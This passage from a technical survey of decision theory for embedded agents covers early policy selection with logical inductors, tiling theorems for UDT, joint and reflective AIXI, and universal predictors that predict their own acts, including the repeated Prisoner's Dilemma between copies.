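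In Garrabrant's example, the market at stage f(n) doesn't yet have access to bit n, so the agent can adopt the policy that earns 0.0575. Demski shows that the agent also pays in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin is logical, such as a late digit of π, if the early market can't compute the coin. The agent also refuses to pay the blackmailer from the earlier sections, because the early market correctly assigns the same probability to a disaster whichever policy the agent adopts.

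In another of his examples, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs the program only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It plants them only if, at stage f(n), it doesn't yet know that it exists. If its designer has given it axioms about itself or let it observe anything, it already knows that it exists.

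### How early is early enough?

The choice of f determines how early the beliefs are. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy on day 1,000,000 with the beliefs of day 1,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it uses the beliefs of day 20. A slower-growing f is more likely to leave the agent uncertain about the prediction or the coin, but it also makes the agent rely on immature prices for longer. With the logarithm, the agent has to wait until day 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to use the beliefs of day 1,000.

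Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f. He says an agent that relies on beliefs from too early a stage may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, and one that relies on beliefs from too late a stage may miss chances to cooperate.

Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could add stages, using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but also base the first decision on sillier beliefs. He thinks no general solution exists, because a designer could know exactly which facts the agent should ignore only by having already thought about all of them or by luck.

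No choice of f gets the agent across the Troll Bridge, either. A slower-growing f only delays when the early market's prices reflect the proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

Demski does draw one general lesson. From outside, we can see what a decision problem would do with different agents, but an agent inside it sees only one world, in which it does one thing. Going back to an earlier stage restores the outside view, because the agent is still uncertain about its own policy at that stage. Each amount of computing then gives a different set of logical counterfactuals, and no single set is the correct one. Finding counterfactuals for a given amount of computing is a less ambitious aim than those of the theories in the previous section, and it gives the designer something to compute.

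### Would the agent keep this way of choosing?

Garrabrant's agent wanted to commit itself in advance, which suggests testing any decision procedure by whether an agent that uses it trusts its later self. Demski and colleagues say that an agent has this trust if it does not prefer to modify its later self when given the chance. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem fails the test. Löb's theorem keeps agents that act on proofs from trusting what their later selves will prove, but agents that compare expected payoffs might avoid this obstacle.

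*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to prove this for an agent that chooses both an act and the program that will succeed it. The proof requires the agent to expect the same payoff from "I take whatever act I choose" as from the particular act it ends up taking. A CDT agent violates this condition in a game where a strong predictor wins by correctly guessing whether the agent will pick heads or tails. The agent learns to value heads and tails at ½ each, but values "I pick something" at 0 because it always loses. The proof also fails if the agent explores, since an exploring agent doesn't always take the act that looks best. But without exploration, the agent's expectations given very unlikely acts become unreliable. The post doesn't resolve this conflict.

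*Understanding Trust* avoids 0/0 in expectations such as E(U | my response to o is a) without using exploration. To someone who knows the agent's program, the condition is either contradictory or trivially true. Demski and colleagues instead read it as a sentence in the agent's own language that means "I do a". If the prior doesn't settle what the agent does, that sentence has a probability between 0 and 1, and the expectation is well defined. They assume such a prior but don't show how a program that can compute its output would come to have it.

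A self-modifying act forces the agent's response to some other observation. Each such act has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might just pretend to solder its own circuits.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that payoffs depend only on how the agent effectively behaves. Any policy that includes self-modification then earns the same as a policy that behaves identically without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, which leaves no later self to trust. They want a theorem for an agent that can't foresee exactly what it will do.

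UDT 1.0 is closer to that. Their first theorem for it adds the assumption that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its responses also looks at least as good on its own. The two-button example violates this assumption, since pressing green twice is the best policy but a single press of green may look bad. They object that adding it more or less assumes the trust they wanted to prove.

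The main theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces this with five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further self-modification.
- Such an act is worth the same as its harmless double together with the response it would have forced.
- The agent expects at least as much from "my later response will be the best one" as from the best response itself.
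- It is certain that its later response, chosen separately, will also be the best one to combine with its present act.
- It is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts this leads to.

Suppose an agent could rewire itself tonight so that it takes the $10 tomorrow. By the second assumption, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then taking the $10 anyway. That is worth no more than the best combination of a harmless act tonight and a note tomorrow. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects to do at least that well by acting harmlessly tonight and letting tomorrow's self choose, so it has no reason to rewire itself.

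Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and point to the third assumption as a weakness. That assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A variant in their appendix requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its responses wouldn't change which other response is best, which isn't obviously easier to satisfy. All of the theorems are about agents whose expectations already obey the laws of probability, including expectations about their own expectations.

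### When the prior is bad

A program that has just started computing has a very poor prior. Demski and colleagues want such a program to act as if it had learned more wherever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the predictor first shows you some practice tosses.

Suppose that on tails, the predictor considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you saw. UDT 1.1 then estimates the coin's bias from those tosses and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. It pays after nine heads in ten tosses, when the estimate is 10/12, and refuses after ten heads, when the estimate is 11/12. If the predictor instead averages over every set of practice tosses you might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the practice tosses and always pays. So UDT learns from evidence except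 where a predictor's response depends on what UDT would have done with different evidence.

Nobody has shown how to get the same behaviour when the evidence is the result of a computation. One difficulty is defining what the agent observes when it thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its entire set of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an act to each possible set of beliefs. But a statement that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any statement to which the market assigns a price today. Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend an inductor's prices to such long statements, so that its later beliefs come from its earlier ones by ordinary conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would allow a theorem for UDT 1.0. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto produced no theorem, and Demski considers the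 resulting version of UDT poor.

In working notes, Demski (2025) reports that Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting a UDT agent's separate decisions communicate. His first proof sketch using this idea was wrong, and he discarded several drafts.

The other, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, is an unsigned working note that has not been peer reviewed. It shows that if an agent may misjudge the value of its best later response by up to ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. It then argues that the error shrinks to zero on average for the auction-based agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, which learns the values over many rounds. Large errors could still occur occasionally, so self-modification might still look better to the agent in rare rounds.

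The argument also needs either an assumption about how the agent's decisions are related or an agent that explores. In the simplest version of the assumption, learning its response to one observation gives the agent no information about its response to another. That is a strong assumption when the same program produces both responses. A weaker condition is enough, but the agent may then settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. If the agent explores instead, it must try every combination of ordinary acts infinitely often, at a rate that falls to zero. It never has to try rewiring itself, because the harmless double provides the same information. But this exploration has all the drawbacks described earlier, and an agent that chooses only once can't do it at all.

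### Who supplies the prior?

Demski still thinks that people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something, but he concedes that it has a drawback. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus some causal information. UDT also needs a prior. A decision problem specifies the agent's present beliefs but not a prior, so the designer has to build one in. For any calibrated problem, some version of UDT does best, but no single version does best on all of them.

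Choosing a policy from earlier beliefs adds little difficulty for an agent like AIXI, which has a prior by definition. It is harder for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, because its old prior may not cover the things it now has beliefs about. Demski suggests that such an agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both.

He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for UDT is what the prior is in real life, and in particular which mathematical truths it should already contain. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent takes both boxes if its prior contains the predictor's output. If the prior contains too little arithmetic, the agent can't tell that the predictor is reasoning about the agent's code.

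## Universal predictors that predict their own acts

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every computable world. Each program that could be producing the data gets a positive weight, which halves with every extra bit in the program's shortest description. A learner with this prior updates the weights as data come in and forecasts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. If it forecasts both the agent's acts and its observations, it provides the conditional probabilities that EDT needs, without a market or a theorem prover.

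### Why AIXI's worlds leave out AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, applies this kind of prior to observations only. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's acts as input and gives probabilities for the next observation, which includes the payoff. AIXI plans ahead using the weighted average of all these programs and takes the act with the highest expected payoff. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

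AIXI never has to divide by the probability of its own act, because its hypotheses don't predict its acts. But none of those hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. They are all *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that. If two AIXIs play a game, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

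Adding the missing world to an agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because it can change how the agent acts. If we add agent 1's policy to agent 2's hypotheses, agent 2's beliefs change and it may choose a new policy. That policy may be missing from agent 1's hypotheses, and adding it there changes agent 1 in turn. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that use it. In game theory, a learner has a *grain of truth* if its prior gives some probability to the true environment. AIXI lacks this in any world that contains another AIXI.

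### Joint AIXI

The simplest repair is to treat acts and observations as one long sequence and apply Solomonoff's prior to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Its forecast of an observation e after an act a is

P(e | history, a) = P(history, a, e) / P(history, a).

The ratio is always defined, because the prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability. The act also changes the weights of the hypotheses. If one hypothesis gave the act a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, taking the act multiplies the odds of the first against the second by nine. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of EDT.

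People had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure in a simple world where each observation copies the preceding act, which is 0 or 1. They show that for some sequence of acts, the probability joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct next observation falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations therefore tends to 0. Under AIXI's predictor, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying world is one of its hypotheses and the acts don't affect that hypothesis's weight. So joint AIXI's predictor can do arbitrarily worse than AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse happens in other cases.

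The proof lets an adversary choose the sequence of acts that causes the failure, and that sequence can't be computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices lie outside its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about those choices. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, and they don't know whether it behaves well in reasonable worlds.

The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 removes the failure and makes the forecasts correct in the limit in every deterministic world, whatever the acts are. In the copying example, the original predictor failed because it kept giving some probability to the sequence ending, not because it expected the wrong observation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to worlds that involve chance, but the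 question is open.

The failure concerns forecasts for acts the agent takes. The positive result covers every step of the actual history, so if an agent takes the $10 infinitely often, however rarely, its forecasts on those days tend to be right. It gives no guarantee about an act the agent never takes. If joint AIXI always took the $5, its forecasts for the $5 would become accurate, but its forecast for the $10 could stay wrong forever.

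### Oracles for programs that use the same oracle

We can enlarge the set of hypotheses until it contains the agent, instead of changing the predictor. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano gave a way to do this in 2015, using *reflective oracles*. Unlike an ordinary halting oracle, a reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that call it.

We give the oracle a program that always stops and a number q, and ask whether the program outputs 1 with probability above q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

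The contrary program SPITE from the opening section now makes a query about whether its probability of taking the $10 is above 0.5. It takes the $5 if the answer is yes and the $10 if the answer is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, SPITE never takes the $10, so the answer should be no.
- If the oracle always answers no, SPITE always takes the $10, so the answer should be yes.
- If the oracle answers yes half the time, SPITE takes the $10 half the time. The probability is exactly 0.5, so the oracle may answer at random.

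Only the last case is consistent. If SPITE asked about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time, and SPITE would take the $10 the other 80% of the time. Similarly, the logical inductor's price for a statement about its own price settled at the threshold. SPITE still can't learn its own act in advance, because the oracle makes a new random choice every time it is asked.

An oracle that can randomise may still have more than one consistent way to answer. For example, if a program takes the $10 on a yes and the $5 on a no, the oracle could consistently always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time. So there are several reflective oracles, and what such a program does depends on which one we use.

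The hypotheses of *Reflective AIXI* are all programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle. The agent can choose between two acts by querying the oracle, so it is itself one of these programs. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach "perhaps underappreciated", but they see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

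### Agents that learn what they will do

Reflective AIXI still treats its own acts as inputs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents whose hypotheses cover both sides. They call each hypothesis a *universe*. It gives probabilities for the agent's acts and for the observations that follow, and it may contain other agents. In each round, the agent does the following:

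1. For each act, it uses its current mixture of universes to forecast what would follow, given that it takes the act.
2. It plans ahead with these forecasts and takes the best act.
3. It sees the observation.
4. It reweighs the universes according to how well each one forecast both the act and the observation.

If the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, its forecasts converge to the truth, including those of the agent's own acts. The total expected error over all time is at most the logarithm of one over that weight, or about 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,000. Logical inductors have no comparable bound. But it is hard to tell in advance whether an agent's prior gives the true universe any weight, a condition called the grain of truth, because the agent's acts depend on that prior. If the designer changes the weights, the agent changes, and so does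 the universe that the prior has to contain.

Meulemans and colleagues report two ways to guarantee the grain of truth. One extends reflective oracles to these agents. The other uses their own construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where agents use that same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists. Like a reflective oracle, it stops the regress in which agents predict each other's predictions.

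An agent whose universal predictor also predicts its own acts doesn't use the forecast of its present act to choose that act. It ranks acts only by their predicted consequences, much as Spohn recommended. A version that needs less computation does use forecasts of its later acts. It looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns that the agent improves on its predicted behaviour at each step, it begins to predict these improvements, so looking one step ahead amounts to looking two ahead, then three, and so on. The proof that this process eventually produces full planning needs a further condition. Meulemans and colleagues show that mixtures with Solomonoff's prior don't satisfy this condition, and they avoid it by having the agent plan more steps ahead as time goes on.

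### Why these agents reason like EDT

Meulemans and colleagues chose conditional probabilities because they lead to cooperation that CDT rules out, and because current AI models trained to predict sequences provide them. A CDT version is also possible, in which the agent reweighs universes only by its observations and not by its acts, so self-prediction is compatible with either choice.

An agent's act can be evidence about the rest of the world only if the agent's prior links the two. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its surroundings as independent, the agent behaves exactly like one whose hypotheses leave out the agent itself. Solomonoff's prior always links them, because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

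Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, had already shown that EDT has two versions when an agent makes several choices in a row. The agent can treat either only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. In their example, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. An agent that conditions on its policy notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act has no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor. CDT has only one version because it treats the agent's acts as interventions, which are never evidence.

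Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues condition only on the next act, which Wyeth and Hutter call "somewhat short-sighted". Conditioning on the policy wouldn't remove every difficulty. In Everitt and colleagues' variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. EDT agents refuse to look, whether they condition on the act or the policy, because they know they would take both boxes afterwards.

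### Playing against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues work out what such agents do in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, when each cares only about the current round. The agent gives prior weight α to the hypothesis that its opponent has exactly the same policy, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the opponent's policy is drawn independently from the same range of policies.

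Let p be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and c the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. Then cooperating is worth 2p + 2c(1 − p) and defecting is worth p + (1 + 2c)(1 − p). The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates when p is above ½.

Suppose α is 0.01 and two agents meet without knowing that they are identical. They start by defecting. Each round in which they act the same raises p, since an independent opponent might have acted differently. If the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first k rounds is 0.001 + 0.999/2ᵏ, p is about 0.38 after six rounds and about 0.53 after seven, so both agents cooperate from the eighth round on. If the opponent had acted differently even once, the agent would have known that it wasn't facing a copy.

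Cooperation isn't guaranteed. If policies that always defect have a prior weight of 0.02 instead of 0.001, p never gets above about a third, and the same two agents defect forever. The prior alone determines which outcome they reach, and their beliefs about each other's acts become correct in both cases.

CDT would still have both copies defect. Meulemans and colleagues respond that a learner whose prior favors simple worlds should take the possibility of a copy seriously, because two identical agents have about half the description length of two different ones. They also show that an agent that leaves itself out of its hypotheses can learn to cooperate in the same way if it gives enough weight to a world that copies its act. This agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's, and giving that odd world a large weight is harder to justify.

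Spohn's later work on *dependency equilibria* allows each player's act to depend on the other's. Meulemans and colleagues build on this work to define an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium in this sense but not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's act to be best when the other's stays fixed.

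### Acts that the agent is sure it won't take

Everitt et al. and Meulemans et al. both avoid 0/0 by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability after every possible history. A mixture meets this requirement if it includes a universe where everything happens at random. Everitt et al. admit that the model then does not match reality, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

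This keeps the ratio defined, but it doesn't make it sensible. Suppose an agent has been taking the $5 every day, and that its mixture contains three universes:

- X, in which the agent always takes the $5 and gets 5;
- Y, in which the agent picks a note at random, the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays nothing;
- Z, which is like Y except that the $10 pays 10.

Suppose Y starts with nine times the weight of Z. Each day that the agent takes the $5, Y and Z lose half their weight relative to X, so the agent becomes almost certain, correctly, that it will take the $5. But taking the $10 would refute X and leave only Y and Z, still in the ratio nine to one. The agent therefore always expects 1 from taking the $10, and it keeps taking the $5. Its mixture has a grain of truth, since X correctly describes everything that happens. As with the cosmic rays in the opening section, the agent judges the act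 it doesn't take by the strange worlds in which it would take it.

The agent might still take the $10 to learn whether Z is true. If it is, the agent gains $5 on every later day. The test is worthwhile if the agent values tomorrow's money at more than 8/9 of today's. But if taking the $10 in Y also makes every later payoff zero, the test never looks worthwhile, however patient the agent is, and it never takes the $10, like the AIXI that feared an imaginary punishment.

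Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic and prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium. They conclude that agents need robust exploration, since curiosity about useful information often isn't enough. They suggest Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a randomly chosen hypothesis, but leave adapting it to agents that predict themselves for future work. Self-prediction therefore doesn't remove the need to explore or the danger of doing so.

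In the limit, the probability of an untaken act goes to zero and the ratio is undefined again. Meulemans and colleagues then define the forecast as the limit of forecasts from models that give the act a shrinking positive probability, much like the trembles that Demski considered. This forecast depends on which models we choose, even when the models approach the same certainty about what the agent will do. Suppose two copies are certain that both will cooperate. If the models give the small remaining probability to both defecting, the agent expects defection to earn 1, and it cooperates. If they give it to the agent defecting alone, the agent expects defection to earn 3, and it defects.

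They also define a stricter equilibrium, in which all agents share one distribution over the universes that could have occurred. This distribution gives each agent's forecasts for acts it never takes, so those forecasts are consistent across agents. But someone has to supply the distribution, so the logical counterfactuals come from outside the theory.

### Computability and logic

Unlike a logical inductor, which is a program but an impractically slow one, AIXI and its relatives are not programs. No program can print a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's exact choice, though one can if we allow a small error. Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program's guesses can settle on the answers of some reflective oracles, so a program can approximate the agent, but it can't determine when its current guess is final. The banknote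 agent A has to be a program that finishes, so neither AIXI nor reflective AIXI can serve as A without further approximation.

The two routes also make different assumptions about logic. Suppose a universal predictor receives the digits of π one at a time. One of its hypotheses is a program that computes π, so it forecasts the digits almost perfectly long before it reaches the 87,653rd. It doesn't give each possible digit a 10% probability, as a person who hasn't done the calculation would, because its definition assumes that every hypothesis has already been run. A logical inductor is given the definition of π and is uncertain about a digit only because it hasn't finished computing it.

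The same holds for the agent's own act. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are uncertain about which universe they are in, and they learn what they do by observing themselves. If we told such an agent its exact source code, it would rule out every universe where it runs different code, and it would no longer be uncertain about its act. A logical inductor can have the source code from the start and still be uncertain about the act, as A is.

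A universal predictor doesn't have to respect the theorems of PA, so the proof that stops the agent from crossing the Troll Bridge doesn't give the predictor a reason to stay off it. The predictor crosses if its hypotheses predict a good payoff for crossing, though a dogmatic belief could still stop it.
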